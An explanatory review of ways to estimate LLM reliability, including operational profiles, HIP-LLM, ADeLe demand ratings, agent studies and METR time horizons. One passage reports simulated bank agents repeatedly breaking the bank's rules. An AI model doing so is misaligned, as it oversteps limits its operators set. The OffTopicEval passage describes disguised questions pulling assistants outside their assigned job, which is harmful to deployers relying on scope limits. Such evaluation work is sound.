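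Zhao recommends using records of use to estimate how often common requests occur, and collecting extra examples of rare requests with serious consequences. These records have gaps because privacy rules may limit what a company can keep and only some users give feedback. A new system has no records. When the frequencies are uncertain, Zhao suggests working with a range of plausible profiles. If the help desk's managers know only that calculations will replace some look-ups and make up 10% to 40% of questions, they should expect a failure rate of 4.1% to 9.8%.

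### Finding faults and estimating a failure rate

Testers often choose difficult or unusual requests because these are more likely to reveal a fault. Zhao compares this kind of testing to driving practice, in which an instructor repeats the manoeuvres that the learner finds hard. A driving examination, by contrast, checks whether the learner can drive well enough under normal conditions. Tests for estimating a failure rate resemble the examination, so they have to reflect normal use, and they may reveal fewer new faults.

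The number of faults in a system is a poor guide to how often it fails. Zhao illustrates this with Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults Adams observed each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of these faults would prevent 100/5,000 = 0.02 failures a year. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2 failures a year, ten times as many.

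Many benchmarks concentrate on hard questions. This makes them useful for exposing weaknesses, but a score of 80% on one does not mean that 80% of a company's own requests will succeed.

Companies can keep their fault-finding tests and correct for the difference in frequencies. Suppose the help desk's testers try 100 questions of each kind and find 1, 5 and 20 failures. The raw failure rate is 26 in 300, or 8.7%. Weighting the three rates by the operational profile gives 4.1%.

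This correction works only if the questions within each category are also representative. If the testers picked the hardest calculations, the 20% is too high, and weighting by category will not fix it. Zhao also warns that weighting cannot make up for requests that nobody tested. A test set with no questions about hydraulic faults provides no direct evidence of how the model handles them, however often users ask.

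Musa and Ackerman describe a less drastic compromise. Their testers limited how often they repeated similar cases, so they found faults sooner but measured a higher failure rate. In their example, the rate expected in use was half the rate measured in the tests.

### From kinds of task to a whole model

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) builds the operational profile into a statistical method called HIP-LLM. It defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a stated number of future tasks without a failure. If tasks are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *p*ⁿ. For the help desk, the chance of 20 successes in a row is 43% with the original mix and 13% with the shifted mix.

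HIP-LLM arranges tasks in a hierarchy. A model's work divides into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain divides into subdomains, such as two types of programming problem. The overall success rate is a weighted average of weighted averages:

*p* = Σᵢ *W*ᵢ Σⱼ Ωᵢⱼ θᵢⱼ

In this formula, θᵢⱼ is the success rate in subdomain *j* of domain *i*, Ωᵢⱼ is that subdomain's share of the domain's tasks, and *W*ᵢ is the domain's share of all tasks. The method assumes that success rates within a domain are related, so when a subdomain has few test results, results from the domain's other subdomains help estimate its rate. It treats separate domains as independent. Whether this is sensible depends on how the user chooses to divide the tasks into domains.

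Like other Bayesian methods, HIP-LLM starts from a prior, which describes what the assessor believed before seeing the test results. Different assessors may start from different priors, and with few tests the choice can change the conclusion. HIP-LLM therefore uses imprecise probabilities, meaning it accepts a range of priors and reports the range of results. As a simplified example, suppose a model passes 7 of 10 tests, and the assessor's earlier experience counts as one to three extra successes and one to three extra failures. The estimated success rate then lies between 8/14 (57%) and 10/14 (71%).

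This range reflects only uncertainty about the prior. In a simulation with limited data and the correct profile, the true success rate was 58.6%, but the central estimates ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%. An interval that also allowed for sampling error, from 54.5% to 61.0%, included the true rate.

The most striking result concerns the mix of tasks. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four models on two sets of reading-comprehension questions: BoolQ, with yes-or-no answers, and RACE-H, with multiple-choice questions at high-school level. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on BoolQ and 55.2% on RACE-H, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. The researchers then varied the share of RACE-H questions. Simple weighted averages of the scores show the effect:

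| Share of RACE-H questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 89% |
| 51.7% | 72% | 87% |
| 90% | 59% | 85% |

The two models look almost equally good when there are few RACE-H questions, but GPT-4o fails more than twice as often as the other model when there are many. An accurate profile therefore matters most for a model whose performance is uneven.

The 55.2% may come from an error in testing or reporting. The smaller GPT-4o mini scored 82.0% on the same questions, and the paper's description of its own graphs ranks GPT-4o above GPT-4o mini on RACE-H. The researchers also set the 51.7% share from the sizes of the datasets and chose the other two to show the effect, so the mixes don't measure real use. The comparison is best read as showing how much the mix can matter, not as evidence about these two models.

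HIP-LLM also assumes that every task starts in a fresh session, so it does not apply directly to long conversations or to agents that remember earlier work, where one mistake can lead to another.

### Limiting the job

A company can also lower the failure rate by routing the requests the model handles worst to someone else. If the help desk sends all calculations to an engineer, the model answers 900 of every 1,000 questions in the original mix and fails on 21 of them. Its failure rate falls from 4.1% to 2.3%, but its coverage drops to 90% and the engineer has to spend time on the calculations.

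Makers of automated vehicles call the conditions under which a system should work its operational design domain. A car's domain might be motorways in daylight and clear weather. The operational profile describes how often each condition occurs within those limits. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has extended the concept to any AI-based system.

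Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using operational design domains for general AI models. Khlaaf argued that nobody can assess the risks of such a model for every conceivable use, and that assessing each intended use separately is more practical. Aviation authorities similarly approve particular aircraft designs instead of vehicles in general. Khlaaf's categories for describing a domain include the application, the people involved and how they interact with the system. For the help desk, the company would use these categories to record whether trainees may use the system and whether its answers go to a person or straight to a machine.

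A more recent position paper, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), applies the concept to LLM agents. The domain includes what an organisation permits as well as what the system can do. For example, a robot may be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor when hospital policy forbids it. Guarantees that depend on the domain no longer hold once the system operates outside it, so the system needs a planned fallback, which at the help desk could be a handover to an engineer.

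### Why language is hard to fence

The limits of a domain are hard to specify even for physical systems. Christensen and colleagues note that engineers can often state the range of a single quantity, such as altitude, but not how it interacts with complex processes like the weather. They instead derive the domain from recorded conditions and count a new condition as inside it if it is similar enough to those. The method requires each condition to be a list of numbers, and a written request does not come in that form.

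Yin's more basic objection is that an operational design domain has to be a condition on the input that the developer declares in advance and can check, and no such condition exists for questions about the open world. "Questions in English about this range of machines" comes close to meeting the requirement. "Questions without a calculation" is harder to check. A technician who asks how long a tank will take to drain may not mention a calculation, but the answer requires one.

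In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how well models keep to a job. They gave 20 open-weight models the instructions for 21 specialised assistants, then asked exam questions on unrelated subjects. On average, the models refused 88% of these questions. When another model rewrote the questions to look like part of the assistant's job, the average refusal rate fell to 29%. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model refused 99% of the plain questions in English but only 29% of the disguised ones.

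Newer models may do better, and few technicians would disguise a question on purpose. But a filter could miss even an undisguised calculation about a machine, because it is much closer to the help desk's job than an exam question is. If the help desk's filter let through 12% of calculations, the failure rate among accepted questions would be 2.6%. At 71%, the failure rate would be 3.6%, and most of the benefit of excluding calculations would be lost. A company therefore has to test the filter as well as the model.

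*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) partly answers the objection by describing how to calculate an upper limit on the probability that a system produces an answer outside its domain, even when a user tries to provoke one. This could stop the help desk from giving medical advice, but a wrong pressure setting for the right machine would still be inside the domain.

### Users and trust

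A well-defined failure rate does not show how people will use the answers. Murthy and Sanneman (2025) argue in *LLMs Need to Go Beyond Computational Confidence Metrics to Establish Trust* that confidence scores address only one dimension of trust, and that assessments also have to consider the user. Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *From Calibration to Collaboration*. They reviewed 40 methods for measuring LLM uncertainty and found them poorly matched to the decisions users make. Murthy and Sanneman's case is conceptual, so it does not show how much a user-centred assessment would improve decisions.

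Suppose the help desk's technicians notice 90% of wrong look-ups, because they have the manual at hand, but only 50% of wrong diagnoses and 20% of wrong calculations. Of the 41 failures in every 1,000 questions, about 24 would go unnoticed, including 16 calculations. Trainees might notice fewer errors and experienced engineers more, so the same model could be acceptable for one group and not for the other. To measure how many errors users miss, the company would have to include technicians in some of its tests and record which wrong answers they act on.

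## Comparing the demands of a request with the abilities of a model

An average benchmark score doesn't help predict which requests will fail. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics competition. Someone who knows only this average has to predict a 79.8% chance of success on every problem, from the easiest to the hardest. The average therefore has an AUROC of 0.5, like Score B in the earlier example.

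People's sense of what is difficult isn't a reliable guide to what a model can do. In 2024, a team led by Lexin Zhou reported in Nature that LLMs made more errors on tasks that people find harder, but still made errors on the easiest ones. The models they tested, up to GPT-4, are now outdated. One possible reason for errors on easy tasks is that a request can be easy in the way people notice but demanding in another.

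Zhou and Pacchiardi's team therefore replaced the single scale of difficulty with many. Their method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), rates each question by how much of each ability it demands and rates each model on the same scales. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is 2 and the question demands 4, although it exceeds the other three demands.

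### Rating the questions

ADeLe has 18 scales of demand. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding what other people believe. Five cover areas of knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The other two, atypicality and volume, cover what makes a question harder without requiring a further ability. Atypicality is how unusual the question is, and volume rises with the time a competent person would need to answer it. For example, ten simple additions in one question require no more arithmetic skill than one, but they give the model ten chances to make a mistake.

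A rubric for each scale describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+, with three example questions per level. In one psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the subject has to say where Sally will look for it. This question might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. ADeLe also records how hard the answer is to guess. For a question with four options, this "unguessability" is 75%, the chance that a random guess is wrong.

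Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which produced almost 290,000 ratings. To check them, five people rated a sample independently and then agreed on a common rating. GPT-4o's average agreement with this consensus was 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

The ratings showed that benchmarks often measure something other than what their names suggest. One set of civil service examination questions is meant to test logical reasoning, but it also makes considerable demands on most of the other abilities. Several tests of reasoning about time contain only easy questions. The difference between a score of 70% on one reasoning benchmark and 50% on another may therefore reflect the questions more than the model.

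### Estimating the abilities

To measure a model's abilities, Zhou and colleagues run it on the rated questions and plot its success rate against the demand level, one scale at a time. At each level, they keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher. Otherwise, a model might appear to lack scientific knowledge when it failed because of the mathematics. They fit an S-shaped logistic curve to the success rates and define the model's ability as the demand level at which the curve crosses 50%.

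About 3,800 questions pass this filter for Llama 3.1 405B and knowledge of the natural sciences. The model answers 62% of them correctly, and its ability is 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its average score to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same.

An ability of 4.3 does not mean that the model reliably handles level 4. A company that requires 90% accuracy also needs to know how steep the curve is. If *a* is the ability, *d* the demand and *k* the slope, a logistic curve gives:

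P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*a* − *d*)))

A model's success rate is 90% when the demand *d* equals *a* − 2.2/*k*, where *a* is the model's ability and *k* is the slope of the curve. For an ability of 4.3, that demand is 3.2 if the slope is 2, but only 2.1 if the slope is 1. Zhou and colleagues found steep curves for attention and for recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. The curves for knowledge of the social sciences were much flatter, so the demand level on that scale is less useful for predicting whether a model will succeed.

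The researchers tested 15 LLMs from the OpenAI, Llama and DeepSeek families. A model's knowledge depended mainly on its size. Models that reason before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, were stronger in logic and mathematics, in picking out relevant information and in understanding other minds. The last result is less certain because only about 300 questions in the battery test understanding of other minds.

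### Predicting success on a single question

A profile explains failures, but Zhou and colleagues make their best predictions with an assessor, a separate predictor trained on the model's past successes and failures. Their assessor is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to the ratings, such as whether the demand for logical reasoning is above 3. Its inputs are the 18 demand levels and the unguessability figure, and its output is a probability of success. An assessor can also take an uncertainty score as an input, but this one did not.

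The researchers compared it with two assessors that work from the text of the question. One is a random forest that uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success. They tested all three on questions from familiar tasks, on tasks left out of the training data, and on whole benchmarks left out of it. The table gives averages over the 15 LLMs, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

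| Test questions | Measure | Demand ratings | Text embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | AUROC | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| | ECE | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| New tasks | AUROC | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| | ECE | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.075 |
| New benchmarks | AUROC | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |
| | ECE | 0.037 | 0.114 | 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, the assessor trained on demand ratings separated successes from failures no better than the fine-tuned Llama, but it was better calibrated and took four seconds to train on a laptop processor, against 300 hours on a graphics processor for Llama. It separated them better only on new material. The embedding assessor did worse than guessing on new benchmarks, presumably because it had learned which topics went with success in the training data and that pattern did not hold elsewhere. It was a weak competitor because it averaged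 the word embeddings, which ignores word order.

For a company that trains an assessor on ADeLe's public questions and applies it to its own requests, the result for new benchmarks matters most, because those requests are in effect a new benchmark. The AUROC on new benchmarks averaged 0.75 but differed widely between models. It was 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for o1, almost the same as the fine-tuned Llama's 0.70. The figure for o1 is probably the better guide, because most leading models now reason before answering. For o1, the demand ratings were still much better calibrated than the fine-tuned Llama, with an ECE of 0.015 against 0.095.

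Even 0.71 could be too high an estimate for a single business. The ADeLe questions range from very easy to very hard, which makes it easier to predict which ones a model will answer correctly. A help desk's requests may all have similar demands, in which case an assessor would make similar predictions for all of them.

Nature published the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's press release *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. Microsoft's own account, *ADeLe*, adds GPT-5 to the reasoning models that show gains over standard ones, and notes that their performance still declines as demands rise. It also reports a prediction accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. The preprint gives an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, so the 88% may be that AUROC mislabeled as accuracy.

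### Weak points in the ratings

Demands tend to rise together. A question that requires a lot of abstraction usually also requires logic and critical thinking, and ADeLe's ratings for abstraction correlate above 0.8 with two other scales. This does little harm to predictions as long as new requests show the same pattern, but it weakens explanations of why a model fails. If every question that requires a lot of logic also requires a lot of abstraction, we can't tell from a model's failures on those questions which ability it lacks.

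There are also too few very hard questions. Even at level 5, the best models in the study had success rates well above 0%, so for some abilities the data include no level at which they fail half the time. The fitted curve could still cross 50% because the researchers added an artificial point at level 20, with a success rate of zero and half of the total weight. Ability scores above 5 therefore depend partly on this assumption. The problem will be worse for today's models, which are much stronger. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric that would divide the 5+ level into further steps.

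The levels have no natural unit. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to give them one based on human success rates. It takes questions that people have answered in studies such as the PISA school tests, then has an LLM estimate what share of the world's population would answer each one correctly. A level would then have the same meaning on every scale. But the people who took the original tests are not a representative sample of the world's population, so the levels would depend on how the LLM adjusts for the difference.

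An LLM also produces the demand ratings, and it may overlook an unstated demand. If the rater missed the calculation in the earlier question about draining a tank, the assessor would treat the question as a simple look-up and overestimate the chance of success. The company can check for this by having its engineers rate a sample of real requests, as the five human raters did for ADeLe.

### Can a strength make up for a weakness?

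ADeLe's random forest learns from data how demands combine, and it is hard to see how it reaches its predictions. Measurement Layouts, which Burden and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead uses an explicit formula to combine demands. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues adapted the method to current LLMs in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (2026).

They began with 18 abilities of their own, chosen for their relevance to work, including several kinds of memory, planning and the perception of objects. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash each rated the questions in a new battery, of which 19,535 had valid ratings from both. On two of the abilities, the models' ratings were almost unrelated, and the researchers dropped both. One was the ability to pay attention and ignore distractions, and the other was remembering to do something later. For the other 16,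 the rank correlations between the two raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.81. The researchers averaged the two sets of ratings, then merged abilities whose demands rose and fell together. This left eight dimensions:

- semantic memory, or knowledge of facts
- episodic memory, or memory of events
- language
- social cognition
- integrating information and controlling attention to it
- planning and simulating actions
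- instrumental reasoning, or working out how actions and objects bring about a result
- object permanence, or keeping track of things that are out of sight

For each dimension that a question requires, the method calculates a margin, the model's ability minus the demand:

*m*ₖ = *c*ₖ − λ*D*ₖ

Here *c*ₖ is the ability on dimension *k*, *D*ₖ is the demand level and λ is a slope, which the researchers set to 1. Ability is on a logarithmic scale, so each additional level of demand multiplies the difficulty by the same factor. A rule then combines the margins into one number, *z*, and the probability of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

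The choice of rule changes the predicted chance of success. If a model has abilities of 3 and 2 and a question has demands of 2 and 3, the margins are +1 and −1. If strengths compensate for weaknesses, *z* is the average margin, 0, and the chance of success is 50%. If only the lowest margin counts, *z* is −1 and the chance is 27%.

Prunty and colleagues use a "soft minimum", which lies between these extremes:

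*z* = α − (1/τ) × ln( (1/*K*) × Σₖ e^(−τ*m*ₖ) )

*K* is the number of dimensions that the question requires, and α is an intercept that raises or lowers all the predictions together. The temperature τ sets how much the weakest margin counts. As τ approaches 0, the rule becomes the average, and as τ grows, it approaches the minimum. With τ = 1 and α = 0, the example works out as follows:

1. The two exponential terms are e^(−1) = 0.37 and e^(1) = 2.72.
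2. Their average is 1.54, and its natural logarithm is 0.43.
3. So *z* is −0.43, and the chance of success is 39%.

The formula can predict a higher chance of success when a requirement is added, although an extra requirement can hardly make a question easier. Suppose the same question also requires a third ability that the model has in abundance, with a margin of +3. The predicted chance of success rises from 39% to 49%. Under the weakest-ability rule it would stay at 27%. Predictions from the soft minimum therefore depend on whether the raters record minor demands.

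### Testing whether the method can recover known abilities

Nobody knows the true abilities of a real model, so Prunty and colleagues first tested the method on 20 simulated models. They gave each one a set of abilities, generated its answers to the battery and checked whether the method could infer those abilities from the answers.

With simple averaging, the correlation between true and estimated abilities was 0.79 on average and 0.61 for the worst dimension. With a temperature of 1, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.76. Raising the temperature to 2 increased the average slightly but lowered the correlation for the worst dimension, so the researchers chose 1.

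The simulation also revealed a problem with the intercept. Raising every ability by one point and lowering α by one point leaves all the predictions unchanged. When the method estimated a separate intercept for each model, it recovered the shape of the profiles well but almost nothing about their overall level, with a correlation of 0.12. Using a single intercept for all the models raised this correlation to 0.98. However, a model's estimated level then depends on the other models in the comparison, which is not the case in ADeLe.

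These tests show that the calculation works if its assumptions are true. The simulated models followed the soft-minimum rule by design, and the researchers chose the temperature because it made abilities easy to recover. Prunty and colleagues leave the question of whether real LLMs fail in this way to future work. A company that plans to use such a model for prediction should compare several temperatures on its own labelled requests.

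The researchers then profiled six real systems: three Gemini models, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 nano and o4-mini. Their profiles had similar shapes, with factual knowledge, language and social cognition the strongest dimensions and planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence the weakest. The two Gemini 3 models stood out in integrating information and in planning. Gemini 3.1 Pro's planning ability was 4.25, and the next-best system's was 2.37.

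The sizes of these differences are less certain than their order. Average ability ranged from 0.3 for object permanence to 5.6 for factual knowledge, but raw accuracy on the questions requiring each ability ranged only from 46% to 65%. Most questions require nearly all the dimensions, so the estimates depend heavily on how the method attributes a wrong answer to each dimension. The battery has no questions at level 5 on any merged dimension, so an ability of 5.6 is largely an extrapolation.

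### Suitability for a job

To apply the profiles to work, Prunty and colleagues surveyed employees in six fields, from warehousing to customer service, and kept 410 responses after quality checks. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18, such as checking, researching and building rapport. For each activity, they picked the five abilities that mattered most and divided 100 points among them. A system's suitability for an activity is the average of its abilities on the logarithmic scale, weighted by these points.

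This score leaves out how demanding the work is, so it is not a probability of success. Suppose the help desk is considering a model with an ability of 2 in planning and 4 in language. One job is to schedule a single repair, and another is to reorganise maintenance for a whole factory. The engineers give 60 points to planning and 40 to language for both jobs.

| | One repair | Whole factory |
|---|---|---|
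| Suitability score | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8 | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8 |
| Demand for planning and language | 1 and 1 | 4 and 2 |
| Margins | +1 and +3 | −2 and +2 |
| Chance of success (soft minimum, τ = 1, α = 0) | 83% | 21% |

The two jobs have the same suitability score, but the model would probably succeed at one and fail at the other. Prunty and colleagues therefore describe their score as a way to choose candidates for a pilot. To turn it into a prediction, someone would have to rate the demands of actual workplace tasks, which few organisations have collected.

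Suitability was also little help in matching systems with activities. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest for all 18 activities, and the order of the other systems hardly changed, because employees in every field gave most of their points to the same few abilities, such as planning, memory and language. Some of this similarity may come from the survey, since people find it hard to notice the abilities they use automatically. Few respondents chose spatial reasoning or object permanence. An LLM may also do a job differently from a person. Programmers rely on planning, for example, while an LLM may succeed by reproducing familiar patterns.

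### When the outcome itself is hard to predict

Demand ratings suit questions whose answer follows from the information given. Companies also use LLMs to predict outcomes, such as whether a flight will be late or a patient has diabetes, where two cases with identical details can turn out differently. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, the September 2025 study that found subject expertise explained little, covered 316 such tasks from 31 datasets. AUROC here measures how well the model ranks cases with the outcome above cases without it.

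The dataset a task came from accounted for only 19% of the variance in GPT-4o mini's AUROC. Many datasets contained some tasks with an AUROC above 0.9 and others below 0.5. The researchers compared the LLM with a conventional statistical model trained on labelled data, which shows roughly how predictable each outcome is. The dataset accounted for 53% of the variance in the ratio of the LLM's AUROC to the trained model's.

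GPT-4o mini was therefore better at some subjects than others, relative to what was achievable. But a company cares whether the predictions are good enough. This depends largely on how predictable the outcome is, and an ability profile contains no information about that. The model's average success at predicting other columns of the same table was also a poor guide to its success on the target column.

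The best guide to how well a model would do on a task was the spread of its own predictions, which can be measured without labelled cases. When a model gave nearly everyone the same probability, it usually could not tell the cases apart. Across the 31 main tasks, the standard deviation of the predictions explained about 60% of the variance in AUROC for GPT-4o and 27% for Llama 3.1 8B. Among tasks where GPT-4o mini's predictions had a standard deviation of at least 0.4, the average AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.72 for all tasks. Because there were exceptions, the researchers recommend using the spread to screen out unpromising tasks, but not to replace labelled data.

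### Choosing a model for each request

Profiles can also help a company choose among several models. *RouteAlign* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that picks one of 13 LLMs for each request before any of them answers. A small Qwen model reads the request, gives ten abilities percentage weights that add up to 100%, and assigns one of four difficulty levels. In one of the paper's examples, repairing a data-analysis script is 50% coding, 33% reasoning and 17% data analysis, at level 3. The router looks up how often each LLM has succeeded on past tasks with those abilities at that level, then averages the success rates using the weights.

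Such an average lets strengths compensate for weaknesses. An LLM with success rates of 95% in coding, 20% in reasoning and 95% in data analysis would get an estimate of 70% for the script, even if the repair requires sound reasoning. RouteAlign partly avoids this problem by also using each LLM's results on the most similar past requests, and another trained model combines the two kinds of evidence.

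On ten datasets, RouteAlign's average quality was 1.4 percentage points higher than that of RouteLLM, an established router, at about 1% higher cost. Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and found that the evidence from similar requests mattered most. A company with a good record of past requests may therefore gain more from searching it than from building detailed profiles. The profiles are more useful for requests that resemble nothing in the record.

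### From abilities to the work of an agent

A model can have an ability and fail to use it, so *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measures propensities, or behavioural tendencies, alongside abilities. The difference is especially important for agents, which have to decide what to do next at each of many steps.

In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how far general abilities predict a model's success as an agent. They scored 15 models on seven abilities, mostly using standard benchmarks for skills such as knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. The models then acted as customer service agents for a simulated bank, producing 1,451 records of complete tasks. An automated process scored each record on seven operations, including planning, choosing the next action, recovering from errors and knowing when to stop.

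The researchers then predicted each model's average task score from the results of models made by other companies. Q² in the table is the share of squared prediction error that a method removes compared with always predicting the average score of those other models.

| Information used | Average error (points out of 100) | Q² |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the other models | 8.5 | 0 |
| Ability profile | 6.9 | 0.38 |
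| Scores on the seven operations | 4.8 | 0.70 |
| Both | 4.6 | 0.73 |

The ability profile reduced the squared error by just over a third. The operation scores did much better, but they come from the same records as the task scores. A company could obtain them only by letting the agent do the work, and could then measure success directly. The operation scores are more useful for finding out why an agent fails. The study covers only 15 models and one kind of work, and it predicts a model's average score, not its success on a particular task.

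Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most suitable system for every activity in Prunty and colleagues' comparison, fell furthest below its predicted score. Its ability profile predicted an average operation score of 68.5, one of the highest, but it scored 54.8. Claude Fable 5 scored eight points more than its profile predicted. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they compared Gemini with different models, but a company that had relied on the profile alone would have expected better performance than it got.

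The shortfall does not seem to depend on which tasks were chosen. When Guo and colleagues split the tasks into two groups, the models that fell short of their profiles on one group tended to fall short on the other. They also restarted three models from identical points in a conversation, with the same tools and customer data. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly broke the bank's rules in the most cases, and Claude Fable 5 did so only occasionally. Adding an instruction to check the requirements before acting did not change this order. A company choosing an agent can use ability profiles to draw up a shortlist, but it has to test the shortlisted agents on the job itself before it can rank them.

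## Using task length to estimate where success falls off

Rating a request on many scales of demand takes a detailed rubric for each scale. A simpler measure is the time a skilled person would need to do the task. ADeLe's volume scale reflects this time, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares models by time alone.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds in half its attempts. Task length is the time a person needs, and a model may take far less or far more. METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then ran models on the same tasks and marked each attempt as a pass or a fail.

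In March 2026, METR set out the logistic curve that it fits to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope. The formula gives the odds of success (successes per failure) as (*h*/*t*)^β. With a slope of 1 and a horizon of two hours, the odds on a 30-minute task are 4 to 1, an 80% chance of success. On a four-hour task they are 1 to 2, a 33% chance.

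Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

These long horizons are hard to measure, partly because timing people on long tasks is expensive. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, as Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

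The 27-hour figure also excludes work that depends on judgement. METR tested a few such tasks separately, and models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR's previous task set shows how uncertain estimates of long horizons can be. The set, introduced in January 2026, had 228 tasks, of which only 31 took eight hours or longer. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours on these tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the publicly available tasks. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier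 AI Models*, METR described measurements above 16 hours with this set as unreliable.

### Why a 50% horizon is not an operating limit

A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of the 27-hour tasks, and it also fails some much shorter ones. Few companies could accept that rate, so they need the length at which the model reaches their own required rate. From METR's curve, the horizon at success rate *p* is:

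*t*ₚ = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

METR regularly reports the 80% horizon as well as the 50% one. The table gives both for three models. The GPT-5 figures come from METR's report on that model, which tdo (2025) quotes in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 25% |
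| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | about 1 hour 10 minutes | 10% |

On the same curve, Opus 4.6 would reach 90% success only on tasks of about 18 minutes or less. A model with a 27-hour horizon and the same slope would have an 80% horizon of about 2.6 hours and a 90% horizon of about 40 minutes.

The shape of the curve accounts for part of this gap. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon rose to more than 2 hours. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The 80% horizon is closer to what a company needs, but it is still a rough figure.

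### The half-life model

A simple theory would let a company calculate the horizon at any success rate from the 50% horizon alone. Suppose a task is a chain of steps, a model is equally likely to fail at each one, and a single failure ruins the whole task. Success then declines with length in the same way that a radioactive substance decays. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this model for METR's data, with the 50% horizon *h* as the half-life:

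P(success) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so a model that succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks would succeed on 81% of two-hour tasks. With a half-life of 27 hours, success would be 80% at about 8.7 hours and 99% at about 23 minutes. These figures are extrapolated from the 50% horizon rather than measured.

Ord found that the half-life model fitted METR's early results about as well as the logistic curve, with one fewer parameter. The half-life model predicts that a model's 80% horizon is 32% of its 50% horizon. The measured figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 25%, which was within the margin of error. The figures for the two later models are further from the prediction, though the shallow logistic curves may exaggerate the difference.

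Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption of a constant failure rate by fitting a Weibull curve, which lets the rate rise or fall with length. In terms of the 50% horizon, the curve is:

P(success) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1, as in Ord's model, and falls as a task goes on if *k* is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and a value of 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord accepted this evidence and abandoned the constant rate.

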